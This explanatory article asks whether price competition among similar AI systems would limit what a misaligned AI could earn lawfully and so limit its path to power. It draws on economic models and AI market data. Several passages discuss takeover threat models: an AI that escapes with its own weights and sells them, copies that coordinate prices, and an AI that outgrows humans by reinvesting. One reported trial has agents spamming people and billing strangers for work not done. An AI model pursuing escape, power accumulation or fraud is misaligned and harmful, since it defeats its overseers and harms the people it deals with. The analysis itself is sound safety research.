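# Competitive erosion of profits when many AI systems offer similar capabilities

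## The argument and its premises

When many sellers offer the same thing, competition tends to push the price down towards the cost of making it, and profits shrink. Economists speak of commoditization when rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. This matters for AI risk because it bears on how much a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could earn by lawful work. Suppose such a system opens a bookkeeping business for small firms. It keeps accurate books, answers at any hour and pays its bills. But thousands of other AI systems keep books equally well, and clients who dislike its price can switch to one of them, so the misaligned AI may make very little profit even if it works without pause.

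### Margins, profit, surplus and rent

How small the profit is depends on whether it is measured by gross margin or operating margin. If an AI bookkeeping business has 10,000 clients who each pay $20 a month, its revenue is $2.4 million a year. Its marginal cost is the cost of doing one more client's books for a month, assumed here to be $12, which is mostly for the computing power used to run the model. That leaves $8 of every $20, a gross margin of 40 percent. The business also spends $720,000 a year on research, training and overheads, which leaves $240,000, an operating margin of 10 percent.

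An accountant would call the $240,000 profit (taxes and interest aside). An economist would first subtract what the capital in the business could have earned elsewhere. If investors put in $2.4 million and the normal return is 10 percent, they could have earned the same $240,000 from another investment. Economic profit, the income above that normal return, is then zero. A misaligned AI that owns the $2.4 million can still spend the $240,000 as it likes, but one that started with nothing owes that money to its investors and can keep only the economic profit.

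Surplus is the value a trade creates beyond its cost. If a client would pay up to $100 a month for bookkeeping that costs $12 to provide, the surplus is $88. At a price of $20, the client keeps $80 of that and the business keeps $8, from which it must still pay its overheads. At $95, the client would keep only $5. Competition mostly changes how the surplus is divided, so an AI system can create a great deal of value and earn almost none of it. Owners of scarce inputs may also take a share. When chips run short, for example, the firms that own them can charge bookkeepers more for computing.

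Rent is income that a seller earns because it has something rivals cannot reproduce. If the misaligned AI found a way to do the same bookkeeping with half the computing power, its cost per client would be $6 a month, while everyone else's would be $12. It could match their price and keep the difference, which on 10,000 clients comes to $720,000 a year, for as long as nobody copied the method.

### The six premises

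In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Many AI systems reach similar capability.
2. Buyers can switch between them at little cost.
3. The sellers act independently and undercut one another.
4. Prices therefore fall to cost.
5. So no one system collects a large surplus.
6. A system without a large surplus cannot buy decisive power, that is, enough to prevail over the people, governments and other AI systems that oppose it.

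Every step of the argument up to and including the small surplus is a claim about markets. Market data can support or undermine the assumptions of similar capability, easy switching and independent pricing, and the fall in prices is supposed to follow from them. Only premise 6 is about power, and price lists and company accounts cannot settle it because it depends on what money can buy and on what besides money gives power.

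"Cost" in the list can mean marginal cost or the full long-run cost of supply. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a factory that could supply all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second firm built another, competition would force both to sell at exactly marginal cost, and neither would recover what it spent on its factory. Firms that foresee this stay out of the market. Over the long run, the price therefore has to cover overheads and a normal return as well, which in the bookkeeping case means $20 rather than $12. The argument holds under either meaning, because economic profit is zero at $20 and negative at $12.

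The other word, "large", is a more serious problem. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 with annual output of $672 trillion, in which four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion. Fierce competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, roughly what American grocery stores make. Each company still earns $100 billion a year, which only the most successful technology firms reach today, though it would be about 0.015 percent of that world's output. Whether $100 billion is a large surplus depends on how much the other side can spend, and a thin margin guarantees a small income only when revenue is also modest. Premise 5 is therefore more likely to hold for one bookkeeper among thousands than for one of four leading AI companies.

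### Who has argued for what

No single text sets out all six premises. Different authors have defended different pieces, often for purposes of their own.

The economist Robin Hanson supplied much of the case for similar capability. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) maintains a position from Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) that innovation rarely comes in lumps big enough for one small project to overtake the world. He adds that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge, because smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a special reason to be big. The same essay describes a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which many specialised AI services, often from separate firms, do the work that others expect one general agent to do. This is close to the market of independent sellers in premise 3. Hanson also quotes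 a critic, Rohin Shah, who expects a single integrated agent to outperform such a collection of services at most tasks. Shah may be right, but that would not weaken the argument much, because many integrated agents could still compete.

Goldstein and Salib reach a similar view of capability by different reasoning. They argue that followers can train a nearly equal model some months after the leader at a small fraction of the cost, so the leader has only a short time to earn monopoly rents.

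Sources tend to treat easy switching as a condition rather than a finding. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says the expected productivity gains depend largely on whether markets stay open to new entrants and let users move to the best product at low cost. It also warns that a handful of companies may gain definitive advantages.

The fall in prices is the oldest part of the argument, and economists usually derive it from a nineteenth-century model by Joseph Bertrand. Philipp Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, applies it to AI that matches human ability in all areas. Dubach expects several developers to reach that point at about the same time. Price competition would then push the price down towards marginal cost, which is almost zero, and the value would go to engineering firms and other users.

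Premise 6 has fewer open defenders. Xu and Shulman (2021) give one of its clearest statements in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, though they go on to resist it. They begin with a familiar story in which an AI system escapes from the company that trained it and outcompetes that company. They call the story shaky as it stands, because the company would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times the system's resources, and the system would take a long time to close that gap even if it grew faster. They reply that the escaped system has more wealth than its bank balance shows. Others doubt that wealth is the right measure at all. Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats money as only one of several routes to power, and Goldstein and Salib describe their companies as "immensely powerful" despite margins of 1 percent.

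### Selling models and running businesses with them

Much of this writing concerns companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models, whereas the misaligned bookkeeper sells bookkeeping. Goldstein and Salib expressly limit their analysis to general-purpose models and exclude chips, cloud computing and other markets. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) similarly distinguishes the development of models from the "downstream" markets in which firms use AI as an input to something else.

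Developers can have thin margins while the businesses that use their models have wide ones. Suppose competition among developers cuts the computing cost of a month's bookkeeping from $12 to $3 per client. If anyone can set up as a bookkeeper, competition among bookkeepers will lower the price by about $9 too. If clients trust only one established firm, or the law requires a licence that few hold, the price will hardly move and the bookkeeper will keep the $9. In that case cheap models have made an AI-run business more profitable. Conversely, a developer with no rivals could charge thousands of bookkeepers a high price for its model and collect nearly all of the surplus, leaving them little profit.

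Which of these happens will vary from trade to trade. According to the OECD, AI can sharpen downstream competition in several ways. Small teams can do work that used to take a large skilled staff, so firms can have competitive costs at a smaller size, and AI search tools make it easier for buyers to compare offers. But firms also need data and money to fit AI into their operations, which favours large ones, and a biased ranking system can steer customers to particular suppliers. The OECD finds that the net effect depends heavily on context. It also calls the subject under-researched and its own examples illustrative, so premises 2 and 3 are much less secure for ordinary goods and services than one might conclude from model prices alone.

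When a developer sells access to a model, the developer, not the model, receives the revenue, even if the model is misaligned and the margin is large. To profit, a misaligned AI would have to become a seller itself. Xu and Shulman consider this possibility. In their example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to train a system called Alice, which escapes with a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Alice can offer the weights to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the training cost, that a second seller halves the available profits, and that Beta captures 10 to 50 percent of the market. They estimate that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, though their stated assumptions give an upper figure of only $750 billion.

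The weak point is the assumption that competition halves profits. Ben Pace objected in a comment on Xu and Shulman that two sellers can destroy far more than half of the profits by undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that perfect competition has this effect in theory and that the marginal cost of software is very low, but had looked briefly for data on what happens when a monopoly ends and found none. If Pace is right, selling the weights may bring in much less than estimated, though Pace still expected entering the market to be worthwhile for Beta. An escaped system that sold its weights to many buyers would also turn its own capabilities into a commodity.

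The newest trials of AI-run businesses show mostly losses, but for reasons that have little to do with rivals undercutting their prices. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test by the research group Andon Labs. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but its businesses made no sales, so they had no customers to lose to a cheaper rival. The rules also barred any product that a customer could get simply by asking a chatbot, which excluded the goods on which price competition between AI systems would be strongest.

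A business that already has customers may be a fairer test. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company that bought three firms and put its AI system in charge of them. One firm's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 percent, while another's remains 3 percent below its level at purchase. These figures measure revenue rather than margins, so they neither support nor weaken premise 5. But they make it hard to see the start-ups' losses as a lasting limit on what AI can earn.

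### The bearing on takeover risk

The size of an AI system's lawful earnings matters because overseers might have no reason to step in while it grows rich legally. A system that made its money from bookkeeping, for example, would break no rules and harm no one, so it might already be powerful before anyone objected. If competition keeps such earnings small, a power-seeking AI has to rely on other means, such as theft, hacking or manipulation, which give people something to detect and punish.

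Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a small trial in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its service providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam until one recipient complained in public. Agents that failed to earn money properly turned to improper ways of getting it, and outsiders noticed. None of this amounts to a bid for power, however, and three days is a short time to build an honest business.

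Salib and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law give AI systems basic rights to hold property and make contracts, arguing that both sides would then gain more from trade than from conflict. An AI system gains from selling its work only what it receives above its costs. Competition that drives this gain towards zero limits what a misaligned AI can buy, but it also removes part of the system's reason to keep trading peacefully.

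## Why interchangeable sellers earn little

The premise that prices fall to cost can be derived from simple mathematical models. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot described rival sellers who each decide how much to produce. Joseph Bertrand, reviewing Cournot's book in 1883, had them choose their prices instead. In Bertrand's model a second seller eliminates all profit, while in Cournot's profit shrinks gradually as the number of sellers grows. How much a misaligned AI could earn depends heavily on which model better fits its market.

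### Undercutting down to cost

Suppose one job, such as preparing a tax return, costs $2 in computing. Buyers want a million of these jobs a year and would pay up to $10 for each. The seller of an AI system with no rivals charges $10, makes $8 on every job and earns $8 million a year.

Now a second system arrives with the same abilities and the same $2 cost. If both charge $10 and buyers pick between them at random, each earns $4 million. But a seller that cuts its price to $9.90 wins every buyer and earns $7.9 million. Its rival, now without customers, does best to cut to $9.80. Undercutting is still profitable at $3, where the two would earn $500,000 each but a seller that cut to $2.90 would earn $900,000. The cutting stops only when both charge $2, because going lower would lose money on every job and a seller that raised its price would lose all its customers to the other. Both sellers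 then earn nothing, and buyers keep the whole $8 million.

UC Davis' lecture notes, *The Cournot model of oligopoly*, give the general result for any number of sellers with the same constant cost. In equilibrium, where no seller would gain by changing only its own price, nobody charges less than cost and at least two sellers charge exactly cost. Adding sellers beyond the second therefore doesn't lower the lowest price any further.

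A seller with lower costs does only slightly better. If the newcomer can do the job for $1.80, it prices just under $2, takes the whole market and earns about $0.2 million a year. It keeps about 2 percent of the $8.2 million of surplus its work creates. Its profit equals the gap between its cost per job and the next-best rival's, multiplied by the number of jobs. This doesn't depend on how much buyers value the work, so the newcomer would still earn $0.2 million if they were willing to pay $1,000 for a tax return.

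When more sellers compete, the best one usually has a smaller lead over the second best, but a larger lead over the average. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on this in their debate, where Hanson lists the number of competitors among the factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Suppose sellers' costs per job vary evenly and independently between $1 and $3. The expected gap between the cheapest seller and the runner-up is 67 cents with two sellers, 18 cents with ten and 2 cents with a hundred. The best of a hundred AI systems could therefore be almost a dollar cheaper than the average one and still make only about 2 cents a job.

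In laboratory markets, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Price competition and market concentration*, found that Bertrand's model predicted prices poorly with two competitors but tended to predict them well with three or four, once participants had had some chance to learn. So in practice two sellers may not be enough to push prices down to cost, even when the market's rules do nothing to soften competition.

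### When sellers choose quantities

In Cournot's model, each seller brings a fixed quantity to market, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. Suppose buyers differ in how much they will pay. The keenest would still pay $10 for a job, and each $1 cut in the price brings in another 250,000 jobs a year. The cost is still $2. A monopolist then earns the most by charging $6, which brings in a million jobs and a profit of $4 million. At $5 it would sell more jobs, but it would earn a dollar less on each job it could already sell at $6.

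Several sellers hold back less, because each one counts only the loss on its own jobs and ignores the loss it causes to the others. If demand is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output, and each job costs *c*, a seller keeps expanding until its margin per job, *P* − *c*, equals *b* times its own output. For *n* identical sellers this gives a price of (*a* + *nc*)/(*n* + 1) and a profit per seller of (*a* − *c*)²/[*b*(*n* + 1)²]. Multiplying by *n* and dividing by the monopoly profit, (*a* − *c*)²/4*b*, gives the industry's profit as a share of what a monopolist would earn:

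4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

In the example, *a* is $10, *c* is $2 and *b* is $4 per million jobs.

| Sellers | Price per job | Profit of all sellers | Share of monopoly profit | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $4.00 million | 100% | $4.00 million |
| 2 | $4.67 | $3.56 million | 89% | $1.78 million |
| 5 | $3.33 | $2.22 million | 56% | $440,000 |
| 10 | $2.73 | $1.32 million | 33% | $132,000 |
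| 100 | $2.08 | $157,000 | 4% | $1,600 |

Two sellers would earn nothing under Bertrand's assumptions, but here they keep 89 percent of the monopoly profit between them. Ten sellers together still keep a third of it, so each earns only about one thirtieth of what a monopolist would. An industry can therefore stay lucrative long after a typical seller in it has stopped earning much. For a single misaligned AI, the relevant figure is the profit per seller in the last column.

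Cournot considered what happens as the number of firms grows, and *Cournot Competition* (Daughety, 2019) cites later work showing that the outcome comes arbitrarily close to perfect competition. Under fairly general conditions, each new entrant lowers the price when sellers are identical, even if there are some economies of scale.

### Limited capacity and unlike products

*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows that sellers who compete on price can reach the same result as sellers who fix quantities. In its model, two firms build capacity, learn how much the other has built, and then name prices. The unique outcome is Cournot's, which for the two sellers in the table means a price of $4.67 rather than $2.

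The original example, with a million buyers who would each pay $10, shows why. Suppose each seller has enough computing for only 600,000 jobs. If one undercuts the other and sells all its capacity, the other can still charge $10 to the remaining 400,000 buyers and make a profit of $3.2 million. Neither seller would cut its price to $2 when it could make that much by staying at $10. Competition eliminates profit only when each seller could serve all million buyers alone.

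An AI bookkeeper that rents computing by the hour can take on a thousand new clients overnight, which is close to Bertrand's assumption. If computing is scarce and sellers must order chips long in advance, Cournot's assumption is the better guide. Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their model to describe any real industry, and they call it "witless" to argue in the abstract about which of the two men was right. Daughety notes that their result depends heavily on which buyers get the cheaper seller's limited supply and which have to go to its rival.

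Even small differences between products weaken competition too. Suppose both sellers again have unlimited capacity, but buyers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay $1 more per job for one seller to those who would pay $1 more for the other. The price then settles at $3. A seller that cut its price to $2.80 would raise its sales from 500,000 jobs to 600,000, but its profit would fall from $500,000 to $480,000. Together the two sellers earn $1 million a year, an eighth of the monopoly profit, although the difference between them is worth at most a tenth of what buyers would pay for a job.

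Daughety cites a proof by Hoernig that when products differ, prices can rise after a new rival enters the market. A misaligned AI that wanted to escape price competition would therefore have good reason to look for a niche, such as the accounts of dental practices in one city, though it could earn little from so small a market.

### Entry and copying

Profit attracts new sellers. If ten sellers each earn $132,000 above the normal return on their capital, and an outsider can set up on equal terms, an eleventh has reason to join them. Then a twelfth does, and each new seller lowers the price for all. Economists call this free entry, and it drives economic profit towards zero even where sellers undercut one another less fiercely than Bertrand supposed.

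In most trades, entry takes time because a new firm must find or train skilled people. Accountants, for example, need years of education. But a developer who has trained one AI accountant can duplicate it for the price of the hardware that runs the copy.

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) considers the consequences of copying "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains. In one example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, who agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If legal fees are well above the least she would live on, the copy can instead borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. So she keeps making copies until fees fall to her minimum. Even if most uploads refuse to be copied, a few who accept are enough to bring fees for contract law down to nearly the lowest that any of these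 lawyers would work for. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of a single person.

Hanson expects some difficulties. New workers must learn the details of each job, and a trade that depends on creativity may suffer when its members all think alike. But he thinks a large number of standardised workers might be an advantage in contract law, since they could share a reputation.

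The io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives the resulting wage as the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive minds to compete for that type of job. If training costs $10 million, each copy has to earn back $10,000 when there are 1,000 copies, but only $10 when there are a million. The more copies there are, the closer the wage comes to the cost of renting and running the hardware.

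Thomas Malthus made a similar argument in 1798, that human wages would fall to subsistence if population could grow faster than output. An Econlib review of Hanson's later book calls that model a colossal failure for biological humans but accepts it for minds that people can copy like software. Historical wages are weak evidence against Hanson's prediction because earlier workers could not be copied.

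AI systems have no living expenses, so competition can push their price down to the cost of computing. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the blogger thomaaaskirk points out that the marginal cost of ordinary software approaches zero, whereas that of AI approaches the cost of running the model. Philipp Dubach's "almost zero" is therefore too low, at least for demanding work. The minimum price can also rise, because the cost of a task is the cost per token (a small piece of text) multiplied by the number of tokens used, and thomaaaskirk notes that more capable models use more of them.

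The argument is most vulnerable at the last item in Hanson's sum. Copying lowers the price only if at least two independent parties can copy minds of similar quality. Hanson expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, in order to control prices. A misaligned AI could do the same. A thousand copies that share its goals have no reason to undercut one another, so they amount to one seller with a thousand workers and face competition only from systems outside the family.

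### Training costs and the number of survivors

Like the ping-pong factories that Goldstein and Salib imagine, AI sellers that price at marginal cost cannot recover their fixed costs. Suppose that each of Bertrand's two sellers spends $1 million a year on training to keep its model up to date. If both charge the marginal cost of $2, each loses $1 million a year, and eventually one leaves the market. The survivor can then return to charging $10 and earn $7 million a year after training costs, because the prospect of another price war deters new sellers from entering.

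Perfectly interchangeable products can thus lead to monopoly, whereas the argument depends on competition. Daughety describes a milder case, in which an airline must pay for advertising before it can enter a route. The airline may stay out even though it would have entered if advertising were free.

Softer competition leaves room for more sellers. In the Cournot example, each of *n* sellers earns $16 million divided by (*n* + 1)² before training costs, and new sellers enter as long as that covers the cost of training. If training costs $1 million a year, the market supports three sellers and the price is $4. At $100,000 it supports eleven, with a price of $2.67, and at $10,000 it supports 39, with a price of $2.20. The market could also support 39 sellers if training still cost $1 million but demand grew a hundredfold.

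At a price of $4, the three sellers have a gross margin of 50 percent, but training costs use up all of it. Like the bookkeeper who charges $20, they earn no economic profit. A wide gross margin may therefore mean only that sellers have large fixed costs to recover.

Some sellers also have no training costs to recover. An AI system that escaped with its own weights would not have to repay its developer, and neither would someone running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Either could stay in business at $2 while developers lose money, but that price would only cover their computing. If many people run the same open-weight model, its price will not stay above $2 for long.

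### Where the surplus goes

In Bertrand's market, buyers keep the full $8 million a year that the tax returns are worth beyond their cost, but only because sellers can get unlimited computing at $2 a job. Suppose instead that the world's chips can handle only 800,000 of the million jobs. Sellers then bid against each other for chips until computing costs $10 a job. Sellers still earn no profit, buyers no longer gain anything, and chip owners collect $6.4 million more than they would for the same jobs at $2 each.

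The same thing happens with any input that the work requires and nobody can quickly produce more of, such as electricity or land for data centres, a hospital's patient records, or a licence that the law grants to only a few. The more interchangeable AI systems are, the less bargaining power their sellers have, and the more of the surplus the owners of these inputs can take.

Economists have studied the same question for the whole economy, mostly out of concern for human wages. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) adds machines that can take over any human job to a standard growth model. While these machines are too expensive to build, ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build more of them as long as the machines earn more than they cost, and a human worker can earn no more than a machine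 that could do the same job. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years in Hanson's example, and may end up below what a person needs to live. Meanwhile, the economy grows at 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. People can still become much richer if they keep a constant fraction of the capital.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a more recent review, is less definite about wages. It examines what happens when machines become good enough substitutes for labour to drive growth on their own. In nearly all of the models it considers, labour's share of income falls towards zero. But total wages are that share multiplied by output, which grows very fast, so wages can rise or fall. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise rapidly, because even slight complementarity with so much capital makes labour much more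 valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate or grow at their old slow rate when natural resources are unlimited, but fall towards zero when resources are limited and technical progress favours machines alone.

The two works differ mainly in how completely machines replace people. Hanson assumes they can do so fully, but adds that wages could keep rising if customers kept paying for services that only humans can provide. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as possible examples. They also observe that total spending on horses has not approached zero, although motor vehicles took over most of the work horses did.

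In all these models an AI system counts as capital, and its earnings go to whoever owns the machine. Competition would leave a misaligned AI that sells its labour and rents its hardware with nothing after the rent, even in an economy where capital takes almost all income. To receive the return on the hardware, it would have to own it. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work, such as stocks, real estate or patents, and the same would be true of the AI.

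How well an asset would pay depends on how long it stays scarce. A shortage of chips encourages manufacturers to build more, which tends to end the shortage, but the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek show that if production requires a resource in fixed supply, and machines are a poor substitute for it, its owners' share of income eventually rises to 100 percent. They consider this a distant prospect. Natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend, and humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth. If natural resources' share stayed at 5 percent, full automation would raise capital's share from about 33 percent to 95 percent, so for a long time most income would go to the owners of things that people and machines can make.

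An AI can't easily escape competition by owning scarce inputs, because it first has to buy them. If everybody expects a plot of land to bring in $100,000 a year and the normal return is 5 percent, the plot will cost about $2 million, and its new owner will earn the normal return and no economic profit. To do better, the AI would have to predict a shortage before other investors do, and if many AI systems forecast equally well, they will bid away that advantage too.

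A normal return can still make an owner rich, however. In Trammell and Korinek's models, the interest rate equals the return on capital, and both rise steeply as technology improves. An AI could then gain on everyone else just by spending less. Suppose all capital earns 20 percent a year, human owners spend half of their returns, and a misaligned AI reinvests everything. If the AI starts with a millionth of their wealth, it will catch up in about 160 years, or in about 48 years if capital earns 100 percent a year.

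## How interchangeable AI models are and what their makers earn

The market for AI models is a good test of whether competition leaves similar sellers with little profit. Developers publish their prices, economists have tracked what buyers choose, and in October 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest developers, published its accounts. This evidence is relevant to three of the premises: that many systems reach similar capability, that buyers can switch easily, and that prices fall to cost.

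Much of what economists know about buyers of AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single account. Developers can switch models there by changing little more than the model's name in a request. The fullest analysis, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), combines OpenRouter's prices and usage with records of what firms bought on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

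### Prices at equal capability

During 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations making them rose from 43 to 85. Most of them release open-weight models. Ten make closed models, which buyers can use only through the developer or its partners, and that number did not change after April 2025.

Demirer and colleagues compare capability using an index that combines scores on eight standard tests of mathematics, science, programming and similar skills. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for about a year. From April 2024 the lead changed often, usually by small margins, and by late 2025 several developers had models close to the best, so premise 1 looks sound on this measure.

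Prices at a given score fell very fast, with the lowest price for a model on a level with GPT-4 dropping about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because they switched to better models. The blogger asator quotes this explanation in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* from the 2026 journal version of the study, which also reports that the token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

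A thousandfold fall in price is not strong evidence for premise 4, because the premise concerns the gap between price and cost, and cost fell too. If both fall by the same factor, the seller's percentage margin does not change. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes nearly all of the reduction in cost to better software and model design rather than cheaper chips. For example, one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing needed about eighteenfold.

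By late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts, or firms that run a model and sell access to it, while closed models usually had one seller. Demirer and colleagues find that, among models with the same capability score on the same day, open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones. The journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the discount at about 90 percent.

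Hosts of open-weight models also change their prices much more often than developers of closed models do. Weighted by usage, the chance that a price changed in a given week was 10.5 percent for open-weight models and 0.9 percent for closed ones. Developers of closed models mostly kept the launch price for as long as they sold the model, and often charged the same for its successor, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet.

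Closed models charged more than open-weight models in 2025 and still processed most tokens, which would not have happened if buyers saw the two as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share of tokens below 30 percent for most of the year, although their figures also show it peaking at 45 percent in August and falling to 25 percent by December. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models took 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the average price of open-weight models, and so collected over 95 percent of the revenue.

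Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where buyers chose a closed model although an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on tests. Moving all that demand to the open-weight models would have cut the average price by over 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market, Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. They list switching costs, trust in known brands and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons buyers stayed with closed models, but cannot tell how much each matters. Demirer and colleagues add that the tests may miss differences in quality that buyers notice.

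If closed models are better in ways that tests don't measure, then premise 1 is false for now, and the extra profit should disappear once open-weight models catch up. If buyers stay out of habit or trust, premise 2 is weak, and developers could keep charging more even after they lose their lead in capability.

### How buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In Bertrand's model, it is infinite for a seller whose product is identical to a rival's. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 for hosts of the same open-weight model, using day-to-day differences in their prices.

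With that elasticity, a host that lowers its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens and raises its revenue by about 1 percent. But it also needs about 12 percent more computing, so the cut reduces its profit unless computing costs less than a tenth of the price. In the short run, then, undercutting is hardly profitable, even between sellers of the same model. OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to the cheaper host, so buyers who choose for themselves may respond even less to price cuts.

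Part of the reason is that hosts also differ in speed, reliability and what they do with customers' data. About 14 percent of them generate text over five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Buyers probably respond more to price over longer periods. Hosts would not keep cutting prices if it never brought them customers, and Demirer and colleagues caution that firms may take time to decide how much AI to use.

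A second study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), finds a much weaker link between price and usage. In records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price across models goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. This correlation is misleading because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues had the same problem, and their estimate was only 0.55 before they corrected for differences between models.

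Neither figure shows how many customers one developer would win from another by halving its price, which is the evidence most needed to support the argument. Economists have had little data for estimating this because developers of closed models have rarely changed their prices.

In Azure's records, over 75 percent of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2023, and slightly more than half did by mid-2025. Most firms that used several still gave one of them over 90 percent of their work, and Demirer and colleagues interpret the rest mainly as experiments. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure in those years, so a firm that split its work between two models may still have depended on one developer.

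Together these findings suggest that buyers readily change models for better quality but are reluctant to do so for a lower price. In December 2025 the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60 percent of tokens, and none of the ten had existed in February. Buyers who adopt new models this quickly cannot face very high switching costs, yet many of them pass up a discount of around 90 percent.

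Paying more for a closed model can make sense when the model is a small part of the cost of the work. Suppose a job costs 50 cents with a closed model and 5 cents with an open-weight one, and each failure wastes $40 of an employee's time. If the closed model fails on 2 fewer jobs in every 100, it saves an average of 80 cents per job, which more than covers the extra 45 cents. As models get cheaper, the savings from choosing the cheaper one shrink while the cost of a failure stays the same, so buyers may care less about price.

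Aubakirova and colleagues find customers who choose mainly on price, such as hobbyists, and they suggest that simple work like translation and trivia may already be a commodity. But they conclude that the market as a whole "has not yet commoditized", and they expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as models become more similar in quality. Most of the authors work for OpenRouter, which makes its money from buyers who want a choice of models. The others work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

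### Where new models get their customers

A developer that releases a better or cheaper model may draw customers from rivals, from its own older models or from outside the market. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, compared daily usage on OpenRouter before and after three releases in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took customers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of rival models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, overtook the models Fradkin had picked as its most likely competitors, but none of them visibly lost usage. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious drop in usage of other models, although at that stage many users had only a free, usage-limited version.

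Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern in more releases. Claude 4 Sonnet drew users from Claude 3.7, and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became very popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models. Much of the rapid turnover among the top ten models comes from people moving to the same company's next version, so it exaggerates how often AI companies lose customers.

Developers' market shares nevertheless changed a lot. Anthropic peaked at 50 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google passed 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI gained a substantial share at the end of August. The two findings are consistent because total usage grew, from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. A developer that handled 25 billion of the first 50 billion could have kept every customer, grown to 40 billion and still had its share fall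 from 50 percent to 16 percent.

This method can miss some competition, because a release may slow the growth of a rival's model without taking any of its existing users, and that loss would not appear as a drop. Other events in the same weeks, such as a popular app joining OpenRouter, can also distort the comparison.

Even so, Fradkin found it hard to explain the loyalty to Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a programming test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Yet Claude remained the most popular model in Cline and Roo Code, two widely used programming tools. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better in ways the test does not measure, or that the tools may work better with it.

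Both tools used a mixture of models, while most firms on Azure concentrate on one. These findings can both be true because each tool serves many programmers who choose for themselves, so usage across the whole tool can be mixed even if every programmer sticks to a favourite.

Old models also keep some users after better ones appear. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls this surprising because switching models on OpenRouter is easy. It suggests that trying out a new model may take more work than it seems to, that customers may have built their software around the old one, or that models may differ in ways users care about.

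### Concentration and the price of the best models

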